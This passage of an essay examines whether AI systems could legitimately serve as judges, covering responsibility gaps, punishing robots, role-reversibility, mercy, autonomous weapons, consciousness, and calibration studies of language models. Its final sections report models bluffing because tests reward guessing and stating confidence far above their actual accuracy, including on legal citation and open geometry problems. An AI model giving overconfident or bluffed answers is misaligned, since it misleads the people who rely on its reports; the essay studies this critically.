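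If this is right, answerability depends on moral responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady also think that responsibility depends on remorse. On their view, we must be able to imagine the responsible party feeling remorse and being a proper object of punishment, and imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed it unjustly. They ask what it could mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. But they admit that the claim about remorse is controversial, and their argument doesn't depend on it, since they say the testimony gap would follow from any good explanation of why machines aren't responsible.

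Brandom's favourite model of giving reasons is the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, and it fits the argument less well than one might expect. A judge who departs from precedent owes a justification to later judges, who can reject it. Those later judges read the opinion and test its reasoning. They usually have no idea what its author felt, and the author may have been dead for a century. If an AI system had written the opinion, they could test it in the same way. (Sparrow and Flenady also observe that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only the part about responsibility still separates machines from people.)

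The argument has more force against letting someone vouch for an AI judge from a distance. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person with a record of sound judgement might properly vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably, even if they can't explain how it works. This could justify trusting a medical scanner, but it wouldn't satisfy the man convicted of robbery, who wants to know why the court disbelieved him, not how often the system is right. Someone who read the system's reasons in his case and adopted them could tell him why, but would then almost be the judge.

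Other obstacles to answerability have little to do with feeling:

- *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that even an AI system that predicted a good judge's decisions accurately would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs.
- The Nation (2026) objects that private companies own these systems and keep their workings secret, so nobody can challenge them on appeal, and the companies can alter them without telling anyone.
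- *What is it like to be a Judge* points out that a company may have retrained or replaced the model before the appeal begins: "You cannot bind a ghost."

A legislature could largely resolve the last two objections by requiring companies to open their systems to inspection and keep every version that has decided a case. Human judges can also retire or die before an appeal, and the higher court then relies on the written record. The objection about correlations is more serious, because a correlation still wouldn't be a legal reason even if the system were kept and inspected.

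### Punishing a robot

Sanctions raise a different problem when no person seems fairly to blame for a harm. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may do things its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept that they will sometimes cause harm of this kind.

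Sparrow applied this to war in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to punish the programmers if they took care and warned of the risk, or the commanding officer, who didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft seems absurd, because it can't suffer.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that punishing a robot isn't absurd. Its author imagines future robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that makes the robot revise its behaviour. These robots would feel no pain, but the author thinks that disabling or destroying a guilty one could still deter, condemn, restore trust and teach, which are the reasons people give for punishment. Strictly, punishment must harm someone, so the article calls this treatment "punishment*".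 The author suspects that people who object that the robot doesn't suffer simply enjoy making wrongdoers suffer.

That is unfair to people who believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer but take no pleasure in seeing it. The article also concedes that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, with no need for punishment. A court should certainly correct an AI judge that convicts an innocent man, but calling the correction a punishment would add only a show for onlookers. This is why Véliz calls punishing robots "mere staging."

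Onlookers might be satisfied with the show, which is a further problem. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players that they hadn't found enough objects to win. Afterwards, 65% of them held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. In other research that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews, people read descriptions based on real AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not that of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This supports Véliz's fear that blaming machines protects the people who made them. (People also blame whichever human happens to be nearest to the machine, which can be just as unfair.)

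### Companies and judges

Companies have no feelings, yet courts fine them, order them to pay damages and sometimes dissolve them. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them. The other is how a group can be responsible as a group. If that is right, an AI judge creates the same kind of difficulty that courts have dealt with for as long as there have been companies.

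A company does have money to lose, though, and shareholders and managers who mind losing it. An AI judge has neither. It would make more sense to hold the court or the state accountable for the system's decisions, just as the state usually pays when a human judge convicts the wrong person. This works only while someone is responsible for the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a scenario in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner has gone. A victim of its mistakes might have nobody to sue.

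American judges are shielded from some consequences of their decisions, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that machines lack accountability because nobody can punish them. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl. She thought she was having her appendix out, and learned the truth only after she had married and failed to become pregnant. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to three that she couldn't sue him for damages, because approving the petition was a judicial act. Judges keep this immunity even if they act maliciously, and lose it only if they act outside their judicial role or clearly have no jurisdiction.

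Judicial immunity is deliberate. In *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), the Supreme Court said that judges must be free to follow their convictions "without apprehension of personal consequences". Immunity removes one source of the self-protective fear that distorts sentences before an election. Judges can still go to prison for taking bribes, and Virginia removed Judge Shull from office. But when a judge makes an honest mistake, even a dreadful one, the usual consequence is that a higher court reverses the decision. A higher court could also reverse an AI judge's decision.

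Defenders of remorse can reply that if the law protects judges from liability for their mistakes, conscience may be the only thing that makes them suffer for one. That is a fair reply, and it explains why people might worry more about an unfeeling judge than an unfeeling company. However, courts don't check whether judges have such a conscience. A judge who felt nothing about the robbery conviction would keep the job and the power to convict, and nobody would think the later convictions void.

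### Sparing people the choice

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can sometimes be good if nobody can be held responsible for a decision, contrary to the assumption so far. He focuses on tragic choices, where obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices one of them, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

Danaher borrows an idea from Williams to explain why these choices hurt. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. If I believe that I married on a Friday and then learn that the date was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and go to Aruba, I may still wish I had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves one patient still feels an obligation to the other.

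People can pretend there was no conflict, accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or hand the choice to someone else, who then suffers. Danaher's example is the moderators who look at traumatic material on Facebook so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but to get this benefit we have to accept that the machine isn't responsible for the outcome and that we shouldn't look for a human who is.

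The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when every way of resolving the conflict would leave someone with guilt. When two farmers can't agree how to divide a field and go to an arbitrator, they aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice. He recognises that companies could call their choices tragic to avoid blame, and that people who always delegate may lose the ability to decide. His remedies include open discussion before anything is delegated and insurance funds that would compensate victims without finding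 anyone at fault.

Danaher is persuasive about the managers and less so about courts. The robbery conviction wasn't a tragic choice, because there was a correct answer and the judge missed it. Most disputed verdicts are like this. A better example of a tragic choice is a family judge choosing between two loving parents who live in different countries. Handing that case to a machine might spare the judge years of guilt. Guilt that changes nothing for the child harms the judge with no obvious benefit.

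Danaher also suggests that it may be better if a machine doesn't reveal how it weighed the conflicting values, since explaining the trade-off would return the burden to the people who chose it. A court couldn't accept this. The parent who loses needs to know what the court thought about the child's school, the other parent's new job and the distance between the two homes, if only to decide whether to appeal. A judge can explain all of that in writing without feeling guilty about it, so a court could take Danaher's advice about guilt without accepting secrecy.

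## Must a judge be vulnerable to judgement and capable of mercy?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object to an AI judge even if it gave good written reasons and the state compensated everyone it wronged. However accurate the judge was, it would fail their condition of role-reversibility because nobody could ever put it on trial.

### The juror who could have been the defendant

Their argument starts from the idea that citizens of a democracy rule themselves, partly by holding trials. In his Jotwell review of the article, Frank Pasquale quotes its central passage, which imagines what each side in a trial should be able to say. The person judging should be able to say that we have all agreed to live under these limits and that today somebody else has to answer to them, while the person judged should be able to say that we run this process ourselves and that today somebody else happens to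 be running it. Neither statement would be true if the judge were an AI, because an AI doesn't live under the limits and the defendant could never take its place.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the jury as their model because it is where we can most easily believe that the judge and the judged could trade places. A juror is an ordinary citizen who didn't ask for the job and loses it when the trial ends. They write that jurors respond to judging "as humans, not as officials". They accept that this role-reversibility isn't why juries came into existence. The English writer G. K. Chesterton made a similar point in 1909, after serving on a jury. He thought that judges, lawyers and policemen were mostly decent people who had got used to trials, and that they no longer saw the prisoner in the dock, only "the usual man in the usual place".

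But the jury doesn't meet the condition very well. In the United States, federal juries exclude noncitizens and most people with a felony conviction, though both groups can be tried in federal court. A man with an old burglary conviction can therefore be tried by a jury he could never serve on. If role-reversibility were strictly necessary, his next conviction would be illegitimate however fair the trial. More plausibly, role-reversibility is an ideal, and a judgement can fall somewhat short of it and still be legitimate.

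Pasquale supports the argument on a different basis. He thinks courts owe people a hearing before someone who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows the loss of benefits. His claim is about experience, which doesn't always go together with exposure to judgement. A foreign diplomat who is immune from prosecution can imagine being locked up as well as anyone, while a juror who could be prosecuted may have no idea what prison is like.

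### A judge who can never be a refugee

Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls role-reversibility a formal ideal, meaning that it concerns the relation between the people in a process, not what the process achieves. While all judges were human, the ideal and the ends it serves occurred together. A new technology can separate them, so he thinks we should examine each on its own.

One such end is surely to stop a class of people from making rules that only others have to obey. An AI judge might serve that end if ministers, programmers and the system's owners all had to appear before it too. A defendant could then tell any fellow citizen, "We chose this procedure for ourselves, and it would judge you too." Citizens would remain equals even though they no longer did the judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-government means taking part, not just choosing a procedure. That view is reasonable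 for juries but harder to hold for appointed judges, who already do most of the judging on everyone else's behalf.

Asylum cases are a good test because the judge and the applicant can't change places. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there. A French citizen who judges asylum cases in France can therefore never apply for asylum there. She might one day need asylum in another country, but that country's judges would decide her case, under procedures she never ran. The applicant also can't say that "we" run this process, because he doesn't yet belong to the society that runs it.

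Almost everyone believes that a citizen can legitimately decide an asylum claim, which would be impossible if role-reversibility were necessary. The applicant needs a judge who knows the conditions in the applicant's country, understands that people who have been tortured often remember events out of order, and will explain a refusal so that he can challenge it. None of this depends on whether the judge could be in the applicant's position, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply succeeds here.

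A defender of human judges could fall back on Pasquale's version and say that the French judge can at least be afraid, and so knows what the legal test is about. Niamh Kinchin, an Australian legal academic, takes roughly this view in Lawyers Weekly, arguing that refugee decisions concern "fear, hope and protection" and must never become statistical exercises. But a shared capacity for fear hasn't made human judges treat applicants alike. In 2007 the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another.

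The asylum case shows only that a judge's exposure to the same judgement isn't what makes a decision careful or fair. It doesn't show that an AI system would do better. An article on the German legal site Verfassungsblog argues that AI could heighten human bias in asylum cases and add new uncertainties. Asylum officials rarely find out what happened to the people they sent back, so a model would have few reliable outcomes to learn from.

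Ebrahimi Afrouzi also rejects the related idea that only a member of a community can judge it. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he points out that colonial judges judged communities they didn't belong to. He is right that outsiders can judge, but colonial courts are a poor argument for letting them, because a foreign power imposed those courts on the people they judged. Asylum judges also judge people from other communities, but those people have come to ask for the state's protection. Whether an AI judge would be more like a colonial judge or an asylum judge probably depends on who installed it and whether the public could remove it.

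### Mercy, equity and leniency

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later argued in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility also makes mercy easier, because someone who could have been the defendant is more willing to spare him. They call mercy central to a humane legal system and "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

People use "mercy" for several different things. Suppose a court is sentencing the mother of a small child for fraud, and the usual sentence is three years. If the judge gives her two, she has received leniency, which means only that the judge chose the milder option, for any reason at all. If her violent partner forced her to commit the fraud, two years may be all she deserves, and the judge who departs from the usual sentence is applying equity. Aristotle explained equity as a correction of the law where its general wording makes it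 go wrong. She receives mercy if she deserves three years and someone who could insist on all three lets her off one for her own sake.

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the same contrast between justice, which concerns what people deserve, and mercy, which is by definition undeserved. Its claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice is more modest than the 2023 claim.

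In *Mercy*, an early draft of a later journal article, the legal scholar Adam Perry tests these distinctions on a real case. In 1999 a Texas court convicted Sharanda Jones of conspiring to distribute cocaine. She was 32, with a young daughter and no earlier offences, and nobody had found physical evidence that she had handled the drug. She was sentenced to life without parole. In 2015 President Obama cut the sentence to the 16 years she had served, because he thought the punishment didn't fit the crime.

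This counts as mercy in law, but not on the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's best-known account, on which you show mercy only when you waive a right to treat someone harshly. If Jones didn't deserve life in prison, nobody had a right to keep her there, so Obama was doing justice. Murphy also concludes that judges can't be merciful in their official role, since their duty is to impose the just sentence and they have no right of their own to waive.

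Perry finds Murphy's account too narrow because a pirate who spares a captive shows mercy, even though he never had any right to kill the captive. Perry proposes that to be merciful, a person must choose as freely as someone with arbitrary power, intend to benefit the other person, and overcome a motive to be harsh. On this account few official acts are merciful, and a pardon only comes close. But Perry agrees with Murphy that a judge who weighs everything relevant and then gives a light sentence has been just, not merciful.

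An AI judge that couldn't show mercy might lack something that human judges aren't supposed to provide either. Two federal judges, Bibas and Sullivan, discussed mercy at an event reported by the Cato Institute. Bibas criticised prosecutors who try to stop jurors from hearing that a murder victim opposed the death penalty, and cited studies in which most people thought forgiveness was relevant to a sentence. Sullivan answered that the American constitution separates judging from clemency, which he, like Blackstone, thinks is a job for the executive.

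### Can a rule be merciful?

If a statute took a year off the sentence of every parent with a child under five, those parents would be entitled to the reduction and could appeal if a judge forgot it. On Murphy's view, granting it would be justice rather than mercy. In one sense, then, mercy can't be automated, because a procedure that guarantees it turns it into something owed. This applies to people as well as computers, since a human judge who applied the statute would show no more mercy than a program would, and any mercy would have come from the legislature.

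A model that learns from examples is a harder case, since it follows no fixed rule about parents. *The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) argues that algorithms can incorporate mercy at least partly. Some mercy is a matter of proportion, as when a prisoner is so ill that an ordinary sentence would hurt him far more than others, and programmers can write a rule for that. The chapter suggests handling "pure" mercy, which departs from justice and is unpredictable, with an algorithm that learns from past cases. It might pick out prisoners similar to those governors have pardoned.

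Under Perry's test, this would only imitate mercy. The governor had a reason to refuse the prisoner a pardon and decided to help him anyway, while the model only detects that he resembles people whom governors have helped. Adding a random element would make the model's choices less predictable, but that wouldn't make them merciful, since nobody called Judge Shull's unpredictable coin toss mercy.

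However, Perry's account doesn't help people who think a judge must have tender feelings. He argues that an intention to benefit someone is enough without compassion, whereas Murphy thinks compassion is required. Perry also thinks a merciful person must have a motive to be harsh. A judge who never wanted to punish the mother beyond what was useful has no such motive to overcome, so on this account she can't show mercy even if she gives the mother the same two-year sentence. It would be odd to prefer a judge with an urge to punish just so that he can sometimes resist it.

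Whether it matters that the mercy is an imitation depends on the person affected. The child gets her mother back a year early in either case. The mother may still care whether somebody chose to spare her, as people care whether a present came from a friend or from a shop's loyalty scheme. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, an essay that proposes considering mercy systematically in American sentencing, describes mercy as a sign of a society confident enough not to demand all the punishment people deserve. If it is society that shows mercy, it could perhaps do so through a machine it had instructed to be generous. Obama's clemency programme already worked partly like this. His Justice Department published criteria, such as ten years served and no history of violence, and lawyers sorted thousands of applications by them, although a person still signed each grant.

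A simpler reason to doubt that legitimate judgement requires mercy is that, if mercy is undeserved, a court that withholds it wrongs nobody. The mother who serves her full three years has a reason to accept the sentence, because we are assuming it is just. Critics add that mercy can be unfair, since another mother who committed the same crime and has an equally small child may not get it. The experiments on likeable litigants suggest that mercy would usually go to the more likeable defendant.

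Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that mercy is central to a humane legal *system*, which is easier to accept. A country that never forgave any part of a deserved punishment would be grim, even if every sentence was legitimate. But a system can have mercy without every judge having it. A country could let an AI judge set the sentence and leave the power of pardon with an elected official who can be moved by a letter from the prisoner's daughter.

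### Seeing the person in the case

Equity is harder to give up than mercy, because someone denied equity gets more punishment than she deserves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) describes a model that predicts sentences. The paper concludes that the model shouldn't set them, because a judge must have room to consider exceptional factors, even if this makes sentencing somewhat inconsistent. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) draws on a precedent from American death penalty law that requires a court to consider each defendant individually before imposing a death sentence. It cites a proposal to extend this requirement to every felony.

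A judge has to notice that someone is an exception before treating them as one. Van Grunsven thinks this depends on moral perception, and that perceiving people well is an endless task because anyone with a fixed picture of another person has already misperceived them. She fears that courts that rely on quantifiable data will form fixed pictures of people. She draws on the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, who writes that meeting a citizen face to face can make a judge set aside the law's abstract categories for a moment and look again.

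Her best example of the danger came from US sentencing law, not AI. In 1984 Congress passed a law that led to strict sentencing guidelines for federal judges, so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply them. The judge who sentenced Sharanda Jones to life under those guidelines had seen her in the courtroom, but a face-to-face meeting achieves little if the judge isn't free to act on what he sees. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

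It may also achieve little when the judge is free. Van Grunsven reports that employers won 92% of the court cases about the Americans with Disabilities Act in the ten years after it took effect. The Act was meant to change how people see disabled workers, and judges with plenty of discretion worked against it. She recognises this as a serious problem for her view, but answers that a model trained on those rulings would continue their pattern, whereas human judges mature, retire and are replaced by others who may see better.

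That is a fair point about a model that nobody updates, but developers replace their models far more often than judges retire. The main difficulty is therefore who decides what the new model should value. Van Grunsven quotes the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who doubt that governments and programmers could agree. Governments also choose judges, but they appoint them one at a time, and a judge can rule in ways the government didn't want. A government that could retrain every judge in the country at once would have much more power over what courts notice.

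### Tom, Chris and the Martian

Ebrahimi Afrouzi defends AI judges against Brennan-Marquez and Henderson but opposes them for another reason. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he imagines a Martian physicist who can predict everything a human judge would write from the positions of particles, and a "syntax monster" who can make the same predictions from patterns in earlier texts. Each takes over as judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed those words. Tom could walk away "with a chuckle", because that isn't a reason he ought to pay.

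He thinks that every AI judge is in this position, since it decides by correlation. The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that persuasive written arguments are enough, whatever produced them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the AI didn't base its decision on those arguments, and that people are entitled to a decision based on reasons. His standard is very low, since both a judge who applies a rule mechanically and a tyrant who follows a whim meet it.

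Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument therefore doesn't support the view that judges need feelings. The tyrant's whim may be cruel, and he allows that an AI system might be conscious and understand every word of its judgment and still fail his test. His argument also fits badly with role-reversibility. He admits that juries, which give no reasons, are a powerful objection to it. One of his tentative answers is that juries only find facts, and that correlations are enough for that. But then his argument would permit AI jurors, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would replace human jurors last.

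The premise about correlation is also doubtful. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers the objection that human thought is only the firing of neurons by saying that reasons exist at the higher level of conscious reasoning. A defender of AI judges could similarly say that correlations describe how a model learned, but that the legal argument it works through before answering settles the case. In the dispute about the car accident, a system that simply predicted the federal judges' decisions would have got the law wrong about half the time, but GPT-5 got it right every time. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that GPT-5 predicted which answer people would regard as correct. But it is hard to say how predicting what informed people would accept as South Dakota's law differs from working out what that law requires.

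### Killing in war

A soldier deciding whether to shoot holds no hearing and usually has only seconds to think, and nobody can reverse the decision on appeal. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend the development of weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that decisions about killing may require compassion, intuition and an understanding of people's intentions, and that robots have none of these. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. The word "mortality" makes this partly an argument about role-reversibility, since a soldier who kills can also be killed.

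Heyns conceded that robots wouldn't act out of revenge, panic or spite. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued that fear and anger drive soldiers to atrocities, and that a robot without an instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire until it was sure of its target. He cited a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all of them should be treated as insurgents. About one in ten admitted to mistreating noncombatants or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to have done so.

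These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse. They are good evidence that anger makes soldiers dangerous to civilians, but weaker evidence about fear, where Arkin relies mainly on the plausible idea that frightened people shoot first. They are not evidence of how robots would behave. The survey also did not count the times a soldier could lawfully have fired but chose not to.

George Orwell described an act of mercy from the Spanish Civil War. He had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands, but he didn't fire, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". The laws of war already protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so sparing them is justice. This man was still a lawful target. Arkin's robot, built to obey the law exactly, would presumably have shot him. A programmer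 could add an exception for men holding up their trousers, but armies would soon learn to exploit it.

Fellow feeling can also stop an unlawful order from being carried out. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they kept killing. Arkin wanted his robots to refuse unlawful orders too, but whoever controls a robot's software could remove the refusal. Both sides can cite My Lai, since the killers had feelings too. It supports keeping some people who can refuse more than it supports trusting soldiers' emotions in general.

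The argument from mortality is weaker. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the people he kills in Afghanistan, and the crew of a missile submarine is in no danger from the people it targets. If killing were legitimate only when the killer shared the risk, much of modern warfare would be illegitimate even when no AI was involved. Some people accept that, but then they are objecting to killing from a distance rather than to killing by machines.

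Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty specifically on them is in force. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging progress, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The Geneva expert group's mandate required it to finish in time for a review conference in November 2026. Its draft text has centred on human judgement and control over the use of force. An officer who calmly approved every lawful target on a screen, including the man with the trousers, could satisfy that standard.

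## Could a machine have these capacities, or do their work without them?

Heyns took it for granted in 2013 that robots have no compassion. For an AI judge sentencing the mother of a small child, that could mean three things. The judge might be unable to show compassion, for instance by writing that the sentence will be hard on her child. It might have no internal state that works like compassion by responding to her situation and then affecting the sentence. Or it might have no conscious experience, and so feel nothing, whatever it writes or does. In people too, showing an emotion and feeling it can occur separately, as when an actor shows grief without grieving or a reserved judge is deeply moved but shows nothing.

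Language models can easily show feeling. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, call chatbots' empathetic replies merely performative, because a chatbot doesn't understand the emotion it soothes and can't be held accountable for soothing the wrong one. A good friend might encourage the anger of someone who finds it hard to stand up for herself, whereas a chatbot built to be pleasant will probably calm her down. A sympathetic paragraph from an AI judge would not be evidence that anything in the system had responded to the mother.

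How much an AI judge needs depends on what feeling is supposed to contribute. If feeling helps a judge notice things and take care, any mechanism that does the same should be enough. But remorse, as Gaita describes it, seems to require the feeling itself.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that machines lack something more basic than emotion. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls what computers do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". To judge, a system has to be directed at the world itself, and distinguish things from its representations of them and what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible.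 It also has to care about getting this right. He thought that AI systems did none of this, and that nothing researchers were proposing would change that.

Suppose the mother's file says that she has one child when she has two. A system that only reckons will process "one child" correctly and stop there, but a judge who cares about the family and not just the file will want to know how many children she has. This difference in attitude is real, but it is harder to find in what judges do, because a human judge also has only documents and witnesses to go on and checks them against each other, as software can.

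Cantwell Smith calls judgement "dispassionate", which is hard to reconcile with the view that judges must feel. He requires commitment, and Kant's cold philanthropist has plenty of that. If Cantwell Smith is right, today's AI systems can't judge, but a human without affective empathy or fear of error still could.

He admitted that people often fall short of his ideal too. The ideal is therefore a weak reason to prefer human judges in every case, because a human who judges badly may do more harm than a machine that reckons well. He also gave no test for which tasks need judgement. Hobbes would have rejected the distinction between reckoning and judgement, since he defined reason as "nothing but reckoning".

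In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) offers what he calls the beginnings of an argument based on consciousness. He assumes that AI will eventually be better than people at describing, predicting and persuading. Even so, it might have no place as a judge if three claims are true: legal practice needs moral judgement, moral judgement needs a first-person point of view, and AI can't have one.

Davis defends the first claim well. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges ask how well a reading of the law fits existing sources and how well it can be morally justified. An AI system might become excellent at judging fit and still be unable to judge justification. Dworkin's opponents, the legal positivists, deny that what the law says ultimately depends on morality, but most accept that judges often need moral judgement to apply it.

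The claim that AI can't have a first-person view is much weaker. Davis argues that scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the self don't match what it is like to make a decision, so AI, as "a creature of science", may lack that inner side. But scientific accounts of the human brain don't match that experience either, and people still have a first-person view. We therefore can't infer from the mismatch which physical things have one.

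The remaining claim is that moral judgement needs such a view. Davis allows that an AI system could work out intermediate aims from ultimate aims that people gave it, and doubts only that it could choose the ultimate aims. Judges mostly don't choose their ultimate aims either. A statute may tell them to punish, deter and rehabilitate, and the hard part is weighing these aims against each other in the mother's case. The argument needs to show that someone has to be conscious to do that well.

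### Writing the fear into the rule

A juror who dreads convicting an innocent person demands stronger proof, and a decision rule has the same effect if its threshold reflects how bad each kind of error is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for testing language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. As with convicting a defendant, the weight given to a mistake sets the threshold, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, a mistake loses 10 points and t is 10/11.

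Most tests of language models reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. Models may therefore bluff because developers have rewarded it, rather than because machines can't admit ignorance.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how well models abstain on a legal task. Each question gave an extract from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case. The model had to pick which of five holdings the opinion cited that case for, or say that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from another case. Six language models, most of them small and cheap, still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions.

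Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. When no option was correct, the most cautious model, Jev, picked a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a correct option. Another, pplx-decider, picked a wrong holding 57% of the time, although its probabilities separated the two kinds of question better than Jev's did. Jev declined more often without being better at identifying which questions to decline, and strict and lenient bail judges in New York differed in much the same way.

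Unlike a juror's dread, a model's caution is easy to adjust. When Demir accepted the answers of one language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but people had to review 12.7% of questions unnecessarily, up from 3%. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person. Demir says that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose how cautious it is, not the company selling it. For an AI judge, a legislature could set that ratio of harms in public, where everyone could debate it.

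### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A threshold protects nobody if the probability is wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is actually right. Suppose an AI judge says that it is 95% sure of guilt in each of 100 cases. That is above Blackstone's threshold, so it convicts everyone. Count 10 for each innocent person convicted and 1 for each guilty person acquitted:

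| Defendants who are actually guilty | Innocent people convicted | Cost of convicting all 100 | Cost of acquitting all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 80 | 20 | 200 | 80 |

If the judge is well calibrated, convicting is the better policy. If only 80 defendants are guilty, then by its own standard the judge should have acquitted everyone, but its stated confidence would not reveal this.

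Language models can be badly calibrated even about their own abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9.

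| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the model's forecasts would have been more accurate if it had said 50% every time. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, because it tended to be more confident about the ones it went on to solve. Someone who had seen this table could adjust its future estimates downward. Predicting success at research is also different from doubting a verdict one has just reached, and mathematicians are often wrong about which problems they can solve.

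ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested confidence in answers that models had actually given. They put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and always claiming to be 25% sure. One volunteer with a minute for each question is a thin comparison, but the results do show that some models can be about as honest about their uncertainty as a person.

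The same stated confidence can also be more accurate from one model than from another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. A court would have to measure how well calibrated its particular model was on the kind of case it decided.

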